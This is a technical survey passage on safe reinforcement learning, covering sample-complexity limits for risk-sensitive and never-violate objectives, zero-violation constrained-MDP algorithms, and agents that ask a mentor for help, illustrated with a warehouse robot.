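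Wang and colleagues' algorithm achieves the minimum number of episodes if total rewards are spread continuously, with no gaps. Otherwise, its guarantee requires a further factor of 1/α, for a total of 10,000 times the ordinary number of episodes at α = 0.01. The continuity condition fails in the cases that matter most for safety, where an episode either contains a collision or does not. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) removes the condition from the main term of the bound. Once there are enough episodes for the other terms to be negligible, the number required grows as 1/α for any distribution of rewards.

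These results apply to static CVaR, which is measured on the total for the whole episode. A stricter variant, iterated CVaR, applies the same kind of average at every step. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) shows how to build algorithms for static CVaR and related measures from ordinary reinforcement learning methods, including some that do not need a table of states.

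Wang and colleagues' bounds are for maximising the CVaR of reward. Keeping the CVaR of cost below a fixed limit is a different problem, and the amount of data it requires may also depend on how far below the limit the safest policy's CVaR is.

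## Why can no fixed amount of data guarantee that a violation never happens?

The data requirements given so far all allow some error. The learned policy may earn slightly less reward than the best one, or exceed its limit slightly more often. The worst-case criterion allows none, so an action with even a 10⁻⁸ probability of violation fails it. For any fixed number of trials, some nonzero probabilities are too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

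### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the forbidden event is a collision between the robot and a forklift, and the operator wants to know which of two possible worlds the warehouse is in. In the safe world, forklifts can't get into the aisle. The risky world is identical except that a forklift gets in and hits the robot once in 100 million deliveries, so p = 10⁻⁸.

| Deliveries through the aisle | Chance of no collision, safe world | Chance of no collision, risky world |
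|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 99% |
| 10 million | 100% | 90% |
| 100 million | 100% | 37% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 0.005% |
| unlimited | 100% | 0% |

A million test deliveries without a collision are almost no evidence about whether the robots are in the risky world, because that world would produce the same record 99 percent of the time. But in the risky world, a collision is almost certain over the next billion deliveries, which the fleet of 500 robots would complete in about 27 years.

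For any number of trials n, some positive values of p are so far below 1/n that the test cannot distinguish them from zero. A billion clean deliveries would practically rule out a rate of 10⁻⁸, but a rate of 10⁻¹¹ would again produce that record 99 percent of the time. The clean-record rule therefore always gives an upper limit on p and never p = 0.

If parking is known to be safe, the operator could avoid the problem by leaving the robot parked. The problem is harder when the agent has to learn which option is safe.

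### What the theorems rule out

Learning theory's standard definition of success, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires the learner to find a policy within ε of the best one with confidence 1 − β. The amount of data may depend on ε, β and the size of the problem, such as the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no such learner exists when the goal is to maximise the probability that a violation never happens in an unlimited run.

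The proof uses two worlds in which caution doesn't help. In warehouse terms, a robot can wait in bay A or move permanently to bay B. In world A, bay A is safe, but a robot in bay B gets hit with probability p at each step. In world B, the risks are swapped. Over an unlimited wait, a robot in the wrong bay is certain to be hit. A policy that is nearly optimal in world A must almost always stay in bay A, so it almost always fails in world B. Choosing a bay by coin toss gives a 50 percent chance of staying safe in either world, far below the 100 percent that the best policy for each world achieves.

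Suppose a PAC learner outputs a new policy after every step and, with 90 percent confidence, at most N of these policies are bad. When this bound holds, most of the first 2N + 1 policies are good. Since N does not depend on p, we can choose p so small that 2N + 1 steps pass without a hit at least 90 percent of the time. If N is a million, p = 5 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough.

During those steps, the learner usually receives the same uneventful data in both worlds. To keep its guarantee in both, it must respond to such data with a majority of policies that suit world A with a probability of at least 80 percent, and with a majority that suit world B with a probability of at least 80 percent. The two majorities cannot occur together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent, and no such learner can exist.

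Safety over an unlimited run is extremely sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Slight errors make the estimate of a discounted total only slightly wrong. But Alur and colleagues give an environment with a perfectly safe policy in which an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities makes a different policy optimal. That second policy is certain to fail in the original environment.

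No fixed amount of data is enough for long-run average rewards either, because a designer can express safety as such a reward. The sample bounds that Wei and colleagues proved for long-run averages are consistent with this, because they depend on the environment's transient time and span, which can both grow without limit as transition probabilities shrink.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) identifies which goals in linear temporal logic (LTL) have this problem. LTL is a formal language for requirements such as "always stay upright" or "eventually reach the target". A goal written in it is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run has met the goal. "Do not collide in the first 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but "never collide" is not, because a run without a collision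 so far may still have one later.

They also calculated how much data their hardest environments require. With probability (1 − p)^N, a learner sees nothing in N samples that distinguishes the two worlds. It then has to guess, and in at least one of the worlds the guess is wrong at least half the time. To keep the risk of error below β, the learner needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ β, or about

N ≥ ln(1/(2β)) / p

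samples. At p = 10⁻⁸ and 95 percent confidence, that is 230 million. The bound holds even if the learner has a simulator. As p approaches zero, N grows without limit, so no number chosen in advance is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms on tasks with a goal to reach. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in one of their two test environments, the number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of learning a good policy kept rising. A user who doesn't know p can't tell whether the learner has had enough samples.

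These theorems concern guarantees that must hold in every environment, so they do not imply that learners usually fail. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms for such goals work well in practice and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

### Why a finite horizon helps

When the number of steps is limited to H, an action with violation probability p per use causes a violation with probability at most Hp. If Hp is below ε, a learner that mistakes the action for a perfectly safe one raises its probability of a violation by at most ε. If Hp is above ε, then p is above ε/H, and about ln(1/β) × H/ε trials of the action are enough to observe a violation with probability at least 1 − β.

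For H = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about 300,000 trials. The number is the same whether the true risk is 10⁻⁸, 10⁻²⁰ or zero, because the probabilities of a violation over 1,000 steps differ by no more than 0.01.

Yang and colleagues prove the general result by turning the goal into an ordinary reward. They add an automaton to the environment that tracks the run and determines within H steps whether it has met the goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the run has met the goal and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability of success. An existing algorithm for episodes of fixed length can maximise that reward with a known number of samples. However, in the worst case the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and the sample bound grows with it.

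Even with a finite horizon, a finite amount of data alone can't guarantee that a policy meets the worst-case criterion. If a perfectly safe policy exists, the learner finds a policy that has a violation in at most a fraction ε of episodes, which satisfies a chance constraint with δ = ε. Setting ε to zero would require infinitely many trials, so data alone can't show that a collision is impossible, even for a single delivery.

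Discounting has a similar effect, because the learner can practically ignore distant violations. Alur and colleagues show that for any rewards and discount factor a designer fixes before knowing the transition probabilities, there are environments in which the policy with the highest discounted reward isn't the one most likely to stay safe.

### Knowledge that rules out tiny probabilities

The two-world argument works only if p can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the designer knows the smallest transition probability, p_min, the probability of the least likely outcome any action can have. A violation is then either impossible or has a probability of at least p_min, and a long enough record without violations distinguishes the two cases.

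By the clean-record rule, 299 clean trials show at 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is at most 1 in 100. If the tester knows that p_min is 0.01, the same trials show at the same confidence that the rate is zero. The data are identical, so the stronger conclusion comes entirely from the assumption about p_min. If the true p_min were 10⁻⁸, the tester would need 300 million trials to reach the same conclusion.

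Such knowledge is a realistic assumption for a board game or a simulator whose designers chose the probabilities. The assumption is much harder to justify for a warehouse, where nobody can list every rare event and put a lower limit on its frequency.

An algorithm that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published in 2019 uses p_min, but it can stop at any time and report how close to optimal its policy is. Yang and colleagues point out that the reported error can be as large as 1, which is uninformative.

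A designer may instead know the graph of possible transitions, which shows the outcomes each action can have but not their probabilities. In a finite environment, the worst-case criterion then needs no data. The designer first marks every action that can directly cause a violation, then marks every action that can lead to a state where all actions are marked, and repeats the second step until there are no new actions to mark. Any policy that uses only unmarked actions is safe with probability one. If a locked gate keeps forklifts out of the aisle, the designer can remove the collision from the graph, which no number of collision-free deliveries would justify. The guarantee no longer holds if someone leaves the gate open.

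Another possibility is to know how quickly runs show their long-term behaviour. Every run in a finite environment eventually settles into a group of states that it never leaves. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines the ε-recurrence time T as the smallest number of steps in which a run visits every state of such a group twice, with probability at least 1 − ε, and takes the largest T over all policies that assign a fixed action to each state.

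In the example with the two bays, being hit is a permanent state. With p = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 0.05, a robot in the wrong bay has a 95 percent chance of being hit within about 300 million steps, so T is about 300 million. Giving the algorithm an upper bound of 1,000 on T assumes that the risk per step is either zero or at least about 0.003. The algorithm can't check this assumption, and its guarantee fails if the assumption is wrong.

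The algorithm takes T as an input and treats every action it has rarely tried as certain to succeed, which makes it explore. It repeatedly computes the best policy for its current model, follows it for T steps and updates the model. It stops when that policy can no longer reach a poorly known action within T steps. Perez and colleagues prove that the algorithm follows a clearly inferior policy for at most about S³AT³/ε⁴ steps. When T is 300 million, T³ alone is about 3 × 10²⁵.

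They also show how to calculate a limit on T from p_min, but this limit can be enormous because it contains p_min raised to the power S. For ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 740 billion steps.

In their grid experiment, an agent had to keep revisiting two cells without falling into a trap. The task had only 12 states and four actions, and T was 19, but their formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The algorithm finished in about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. On another small example, far fewer samples were typically enough, so the proven sample requirements are probably much higher than necessary.

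### Learning the worst path

If only the possibility of an outcome matters, a learner has no reason to estimate its probability. Worst-path reinforcement learning takes this approach. The agent maximises the lowest total reward that any possible run can produce, and the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and the minimum is over all next states with positive probability. An outcome with probability 10⁻⁸ has the same effect as one with probability one half. In episodes of fixed length without discounting, if the penalty for a violation outweighs everything else the agent can earn, the best policy avoids violations altogether whenever that is possible.

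With a simulator, the learner samples every action in every state and takes the minimum over the next states it has seen. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove that about

SA / p_min

samples are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that on some problems no algorithm can do with substantially fewer. The number depends on neither the accuracy ε nor the discount factor.

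The upper bound holds because the learner only has to see the worst outcome of each action once in each state. It misses that outcome in n samples with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. To keep the probability of missing it for any of the SA state-action pairs below β, n has to be about ln(SA/β)/p_min. With 1,000 states, four actions, p_min = 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, that is about 1,130 samples per state-action pair, or 4.5 million in total.

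The relaxed limit on average cost needed roughly 4 billion samples for a problem of the same size, so the stricter criterion can need far fewer if the least likely outcome isn't very rare. If that outcome has probability p_min = 10⁻⁶, though, the stricter criterion needs 45 billion samples. The learner also needs to know p_min to decide when to stop.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same goal without a simulator. Their algorithm, MaxWP, treats outcomes it has not yet observed as impossible and always follows the policy that looks best under that assumption. Its estimates can therefore be too high but never too low. If an overrated action looks best, the agent keeps choosing it until the bad outcome occurs and the estimate falls.

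The agent's total shortfall from the best policy has a fixed limit, however many episodes it runs. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, each combination of state and action adds up to about H/(v × p′) to this limit. p′ is the probability of the action's least likely outcome, and v is the smallest probability of visiting the combination in an episode, among policies that can visit it. If the least likely outcome is the bad one and both probabilities are 0.01, it may occur only once in 10,000 episodes. The lower bound of Du and colleagues also contains v and p′.

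The agent eventually stops making serious mistakes, but nobody can tell from the data when that has happened. Du and colleagues left open how to return a final worst-path policy with a stated confidence, because it is hard to determine when the algorithm should stop. As in the two-world problem, the observed data can't distinguish an impossible outcome from a rare one that hasn't occurred yet.

### Planning for bad luck at every step

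Iterated CVaR, which averages the worst fraction α of outcomes at every step, is less extreme than the worst path:

V(s) = r(s, a) + CVaR_α(V(s′)).

In this formula CVaR applies to rewards, so the worst outcomes are the lowest values.

Unlike ordinary CVaR, which averages over the worst episodes, iterated CVaR averages over the worst outcomes of each move. Suppose a robot makes five moves, each with an independent 10 percent chance of a scrape that costs 1. The average cost of an episode is 0.5. Ordinary CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1.9, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Iterated CVaR at the same α is 5, because the worst tenth of outcomes on every move is a scrape. Only one episode in 100,000 has five scrapes.

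Du and colleagues recommend the criterion for cases where a catastrophe is unacceptable at any stage. Their example is an unmanned helicopter that may have a sensor or control failure at any moment. The policy should keep it from crashing even if one happens.

If α is no larger than p_min, the worst fraction α contains nothing but the worst outcome, and iterated CVaR becomes the worst-path criterion. For larger α, the learner has to estimate probabilities again, and the data requirement can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Du and colleagues prove that on some problems every algorithm needs at least about

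A / (α^(H−1) ε²)

episodes. With α = 0.1 and H = 5, the factor 1/α^(H−1) is 10⁴, or 10,000. Ordinary CVaR at the same α adds only a factor of 10 to its lower bound. Doubling the episode to ten steps raises the iterated factor to a billion.

No fixed amount of data is enough because the worst-case criterion gives full weight to states the agent hardly ever reaches. A state that the agent reaches only after four unlucky transitions, each with probability 0.1, comes up on average once in 10,000 episodes, but the right action there may determine the value of the whole policy. The agent can't learn anything about that action until it reaches the state by chance.

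The exponential factor does not apply to every environment. If a policy visits each state it can reach at a given step with probability at least w, the upper bound uses 1/w instead whenever 1/w is smaller than the exponential factor. With w = 0.01, the factor is 100 instead of 10,000. The full upper bound is this factor times H³S²A/(α²ε²), and the lower bound does not fully match its dependence on 1/α².

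With a simulator, the learner doesn't have to wait to reach the rare state, because it can start there. For problems with discounting, Deng and colleagues prove that about SA/((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²) samples are enough, and that some problems require at least about (1 − γα)SA/((1 − γ)⁴αε²). Neither bound grows exponentially with the horizon.

With γ = 0.8 (a horizon of about five steps) and α = 0.1, iterated CVaR needs about 46 to 500 times as many samples as an ordinary average, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor of 10,000 therefore comes mainly from having to reach rare states by chance.

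### Discarding an action after one violation

No number of trials without a violation can prove that an action is perfectly safe, but a single violation proves that it isn't. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) bases its algorithms on this asymmetry. In the simplest version, the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, sees whether it causes damage, and permanently discards any action that does.

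The rule never discards a perfectly safe action. It also limits exposure, the number of times the agent uses an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. An action with damage probability p takes 1/p uses on average to cause its first damage, so expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/p over the unsafe actions. If three out of ten actions are unsafe, with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the agent uses them at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 times on average. However long it runs, it causes at most three violations, one per unsafe action.

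If the agent picks uniformly among the remaining actions, it discards all three unsafe ones within 1,270 rounds on average, and within about 5,100 rounds with 95 percent probability. From then on it is perfectly safe. These figures depend on every unsafe action having a damage probability of at least 0.01. The algorithm can run without this minimum, but an observer needs to know it to conclude that no unsafe actions remain. If one of the unsafe actions had a damage probability of 10⁻⁸, the agent would use it 100 million times on average before discarding it.

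Tolerating some risk makes the task harder. If actions with a damage rate of up to 1 in 100 are acceptable, a single violation no longer proves that an action is unacceptable, and the agent has to collect evidence about the rate. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test that compares how well two rates explain the record. Suppose the agent should discard actions with rates above 0.01 and have at most a 5 percent chance of discarding any action with a rate of 0.005 or less. The agent then uses an action just above the limit up to about 1,540 times on average before discarding it, compared with about 100 times under a zero-tolerance rule.

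In a full environment, damage can occur several steps after the mistake that made it unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues handle the delay with a barrier function B(s, a), which starts at 0 for every state and action. After each transition to a next state s′, the agent adds two terms to it:

log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

D is 1 if damage occurred and 0 if not. Damage makes the logarithm minus infinity, which permanently rules out the action in that state. If every action in s′ already has a value of minus infinity, the second term rules out the action that led to s′. Values of minus infinity therefore spread backwards from the damage to the earlier choices that made it possible.

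The barrier doesn't depend on rewards, so an agent can learn which actions are safe before learning which ones earn high rewards, or reuse the same barrier for another task. If the designer permits a fixed number of damaging events per run, the number still allowed becomes part of the state, much as the remaining budget does in Sauté RL.

With a simulator, the expected number of samples until the barrier is correct everywhere is at most

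(L + 1) × (SA / p_min) × ln(SA + 1),

where L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage it can cause. For 1,000 states, four actions, p_min = 0.01 and a delay of ten steps, the bound is about 36 million samples. Castellano and colleagues describe it as loose. Their simulations agreed with the theory, and in a navigation task they suggest that learning the barrier first can help the agent learn to reach its goal.

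The guarantee depends on a reliable damage signal, since one false alarm makes the agent discard a safe action forever. It also allows up to one directly observed violation for each combination of state and action, or up to 4,000 in this example. That many may be acceptable in a simulator, or if the only damage is scratched racking. If a violation destroys the robot or kills a driver, even one is unacceptable, and the agent has to learn about the danger in some other way, such as from a mentor who already knows it.

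## Can an agent avoid its first violation while it is still learning?

If even one violation is unacceptable, an agent has to find out which actions are dangerous without taking them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

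An agent can therefore avoid its first violation only if it has something besides its own trials to rely on. This could be a starting policy known to be safe, a person it can ask, or a simulator in which violations do no harm. What each can guarantee depends on how a violation is defined.

### Three ways to count violations

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to count violations of an expected-cost limit during training. Let J_k be the expected cost of the agent's policy in episode k. Suppose a robot with a limit of 5 alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 2 and one with an expected cost of 8.

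| Count over K episodes | Formula | Result for 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Safe episodes cancel unsafe ones | sum of (J_k − d) | 0 |
| Only excesses count | sum of max(J_k − d, 0) | 1,500 |
| No excess in any episode | J_k ≤ d for every k | fails at the first policy with a cost of 8 |

The cancelling count makes this robot look perfectly safe, and Yu and colleagues note that such swings occur in practice. Counting only the excesses exposes them, but the usual guarantee for this count still lets the total grow in proportion to √K, so the total has no upper limit even though the average excess per episode falls towards zero. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) shows how to modify an algorithm built for the cancelling count so that it also limits the excesses. One change is that the weight on safety depends only on estimated excesses, so safe episodes no longer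 offset unsafe ones.

All three counts use expected costs, so even an agent with no violations under the strictest one may hit a forklift on the crossing.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

An agent can meet an expected-cost limit d in every training episode, with high confidence, if it starts with a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost c₀ is below d. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves this for an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The algorithm's regret, the total reward it gives up compared with the best policy that meets the limit, grows only as √K over K episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the average regret per episode is ten times smaller.

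Before each episode, the algorithm

1. estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes, with a margin of error for each action that shrinks as 1/√N after N visits
2. adds a multiple of this margin to the estimated reward, which makes unfamiliar actions look attractive
3. adds another multiple to the estimated cost, which makes unfamiliar actions look expensive
4. runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

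At first, the pessimistic estimate of even the safe policy's cost may be too high. The agent runs that policy anyway until the estimate falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. By contrast, the online algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang uses optimistic estimates for costs as well as rewards.

Suppose the warehouse robot knows that the aisle is safe, with an expected cost of 3. It takes the aisle until its pessimistic estimate is down to 4. All it knows about the crossing is that one delivery can't cost more than 1,000. If it takes the crossing with probability q, its expected cost is at most 4(1 − q) + 1,000q, which is within the budget of 5 if q is at most about 0.001. The robot can therefore try the crossing about once in 1,000 deliveries. As it completes crossings without a collision, its estimate of the risk falls and it can use the route more often. After about 600 clean crossings, the collision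 rate is below 0.005 at 95 percent confidence, and the robot can take the crossing every time. (The real algorithm would need more data because its estimates have to hold in all episodes at once.)

If every crossing ended in a collision, the robot would hit a forklift on its first attempt without ever having violated the expected-cost limit. The calculation also relies on the cost ceiling of 1,000, because without a ceiling no value of q above zero would be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) identifies two assumptions that such zero-violation results generally need: a bounded violation at each step, and a baseline policy with a known amount of slack.

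The slack, d − c₀, determines how long the agent must wait before exploring. In a small problem with ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 1, Liu, Zhou and colleagues' bound lets the agent run only the safe policy for up to about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### If the safe policy is unknown

An agent that knows a safe policy exists must still choose its first policy without knowing which policies are safe. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for an agent that knows the cost c₀ of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. The algorithm estimates costs optimistically, which leaves room to explore, and aims for a budget slightly below d, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√k by episode k. Early policies may exceed d, but the total violation stays below a fixed number however long training continues.

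Liu, Zhou and colleagues use the cancelling count for this result, so later episodes under budget can make up for early ones over it. In the same small problem, with a budget of 5, the fixed number is more than 200 million units of cost, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is an upper limit from a proof, and an actual agent may do far better.

Designers often have a safe policy to start from. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a cautious rule-based driving program that puts collision avoidance first and enforces strict speed limits. Such a program may drive slowly, but a starting policy only has to be safe by some margin.

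### Less caution for the same guarantee

An agent that is too pessimistic rules out good policies for longer than necessary and so loses reward. Later work reduced this loss while still requiring every episode to meet the limit.

| Algorithm | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | H³√(S³AK) / (d − c₀) |
| DOPE (2022) | H³√(S²AK) / (d − c₀) |
| DOPE+ (2024) | H^2.5 √(S²AK) / (d − c₀) |

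With 1,000 states and 100 steps per episode, the regret bound for DOPE+ is about 316 times lower than the one for OptPess-LP. Because average regret over K episodes falls as 1/√K, DOPE+ needs about 100,000 times fewer episodes to guarantee the same average loss.

The earlier DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, assumed that an error in a transition probability could affect the whole remaining cost, up to H, at every step. DOPE+, by Yu and colleagues, makes a smaller allowance for these errors by bounding how much the remaining cost can vary over an entire episode. Even without a safety limit, no algorithm can have regret below about H^1.5 √(SAK) on every problem. DOPE+ is within a factor of √S of that minimum if the slack is a fixed share of H.

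In October 2026, Li and colleagues extended the zero-violation guarantee to agents with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. One of their algorithms explores before anyone has decided how to weigh the objectives, then computes a safe policy for any weighting without further trials. One part of the agent's shortfall from the best safe trade-off shrinks as 1/√T over T episodes, and more computation can reduce the rest. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid all violations. If it knows neither, the total violation is at most a constant.

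Researchers have extended the approach to other settings. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes each exploratory policy with a safe baseline, much as the warehouse robot mixes its two routes, so that the limits hold in every episode. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) covers environments that can be described as linear functions of known features, and also assumes a strictly safe starting policy. For learning from human feedback, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every exploratory policy stays below its limits by a positive margin. If each update fails with probability β, the guarantee holds across T updates with probability at least 1 − Tβ.

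### Limits on every step

Li and colleagues can also limit the cost of a single step, but only in expectation. Xiong, Du and Huang set a stricter standard in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*. They add up the excess cost of every state the agent actually enters, and they do not assume that it knows any safe action. They point out that an agent that starts with no knowledge can't have zero violations under these conditions.

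The SUCBVI algorithm begins by treating every action as safe. It records which states each action has led to and which of those states were unsafe. Before each episode, it works backwards from the unsafe states, as a designer can with a known transition graph. It rules out every action that, according to its records, could lead to an unsafe state or leave the agent without a safe action.

Over T steps, the total excess over the limit is at most about √(ST) + S²AH². The √(ST) term comes from noise in the cost observations. If each of S states comes up T/S times, the agent can't reliably detect an excess smaller than about √(S/T), and incurring that excess on all T steps adds up to √(ST). Xiong, Du and Huang prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth on every problem. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount g, the bound becomes S/g + S²AH². This bound doesn't grow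 with T, so the agent eventually stops violating the limit, but only after it has entered unsafe states.

### Asking which actions are safe

A person can often tell that an action is unsafe before a robot takes it. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) study a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs, run over electrical cords or vacuum up its owner's possessions. Between episodes, the robot can ask whether an action would be safe in a state it has already seen, and the owner answers yes or no.

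The algorithm, SABRE, starts with a known safe policy, such as not moving, and a set of possible safety rules, one of which must be correct. Each answer about whether an action is safe eliminates the rules that contradict it. The remaining rules may still classify some actions differently, and the states where this happens form the region of disagreement. SABRE temporarily replaces the task reward with a reward for reaching that region, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds a policy that gets there using only actions that are safe under every remaining rule. The robot might drive to the top of the stairs, stop, and later ask whether it could have continued. Once little disagreement is left, SABRE optimises the original task.

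Under the method's assumptions, the robot never takes an unsafe action during training, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost. The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The final policy may miss some reward by avoiding actions that are safe but still in dispute. For rewards of at most 1 per step, Bennett and colleagues show that this loss is at most H × U, where H is the number of steps in an episode and U is the highest probability with which any safe policy reaches a disputed state. With 100 steps and U = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1.

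Yes-or-no answers carry less information than measurements of how close each action came to the danger limit, which a robot can use to extrapolate to new states. If it knows only that one position was safe and another was not, it remains uncertain about every position in between. The guarantee also holds only if the owner answers correctly. For the warehouse crossing, someone would have to decide whether an action with a one-in-1,000 risk counts as safe.

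### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

Most of the algorithms above reset the agent at the start of each episode, so no mistake is permanent. Without resets, exploring every option can be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that eventually act optimally in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They prove that such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An incapacitated agent no longer has any recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction.

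The proof starts from the fact that an agent that has to be optimal in every environment can never rule out a course of action for good. Suppose it has tried one 50 times, always with bad results. In some possible environment, the first 50 attempts go exactly as they did, and the 51st brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent can't ignore that possibility, so it must try again, and the same reasoning applies after every further failure. It therefore repeats every possible course of action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If one of them has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually.

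The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also relies on a very demanding definition of success, though the agent only has to do as well as possible from its current situation. A destroyed agent with no useful options left therefore counts as optimal.

An agent with less ambitious goals can stop exploring. In another example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a second gives nothing until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 per step after that. If the second action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent's prior beliefs imply only a 1 in 103 chance that it ever will, and another test is not worth the lost reward. The theorem also doesn't rule out limited exploration. A robot with a reliable map can try two aisles to see which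 is faster, if it already has good reason to think both are free of forklifts.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from exploring, and the probability of doing so falls to zero over time. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor. They prefer this to a mentor who only vetoes bad actions, because a person may never attempt a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions but still fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. But Mentee has to weigh every computable environment, so it is an idealised agent rather than a practical algorithm.

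### How often does the agent have to ask?

A mentor is of limited use if the agent must ask at every step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine when an agent can ask less and less often and still avoid irreparable harm. In each of T rounds, it sees a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The agent's aim is to maximise the product

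μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

which is its probability of getting through all T rounds.

Ordinary learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, and requires only that the average loss per round fall to zero. An agent that makes √T fatal mistakes in T rounds meets that standard. When payoffs are multiplied, small risks accumulate over the rounds, as they do over repeated deliveries on the crossing. Regret is then the mentor's probability of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's, and Plaut and colleagues want this difference to approach zero as T grows.

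The agent never observes the payoffs, because it can't see how likely an accident was when none occurred. It instead assumes that similar situations have similar risks. If the mentor chose an action in situation x′, taking that action in situation x adds a risk of at most G times the distance between x and x′, where G is a constant.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, each situation is a point between 0 and 1, and that interval is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. With G = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025. An agent that acts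 for a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

The result is very different if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and that a standard learner could learn this set if there were no catastrophes. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that predicted the wrong answer. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. As T grows, both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero.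 The designer sets the distance rule according to T, so an agent with a longer task has to be more cautious from the start.

This guarantee covers only survival, and an agent could survive without doing anything useful. In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues added rewards and actions with permanent effects, without resets. They define regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the agent's total reward. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret includes the reward lost at every later step. They prove that this regret is at most T + 1 times a bound on the regret for avoiding catastrophe. If that bound approaches zero, the average loss of reward per step does too.

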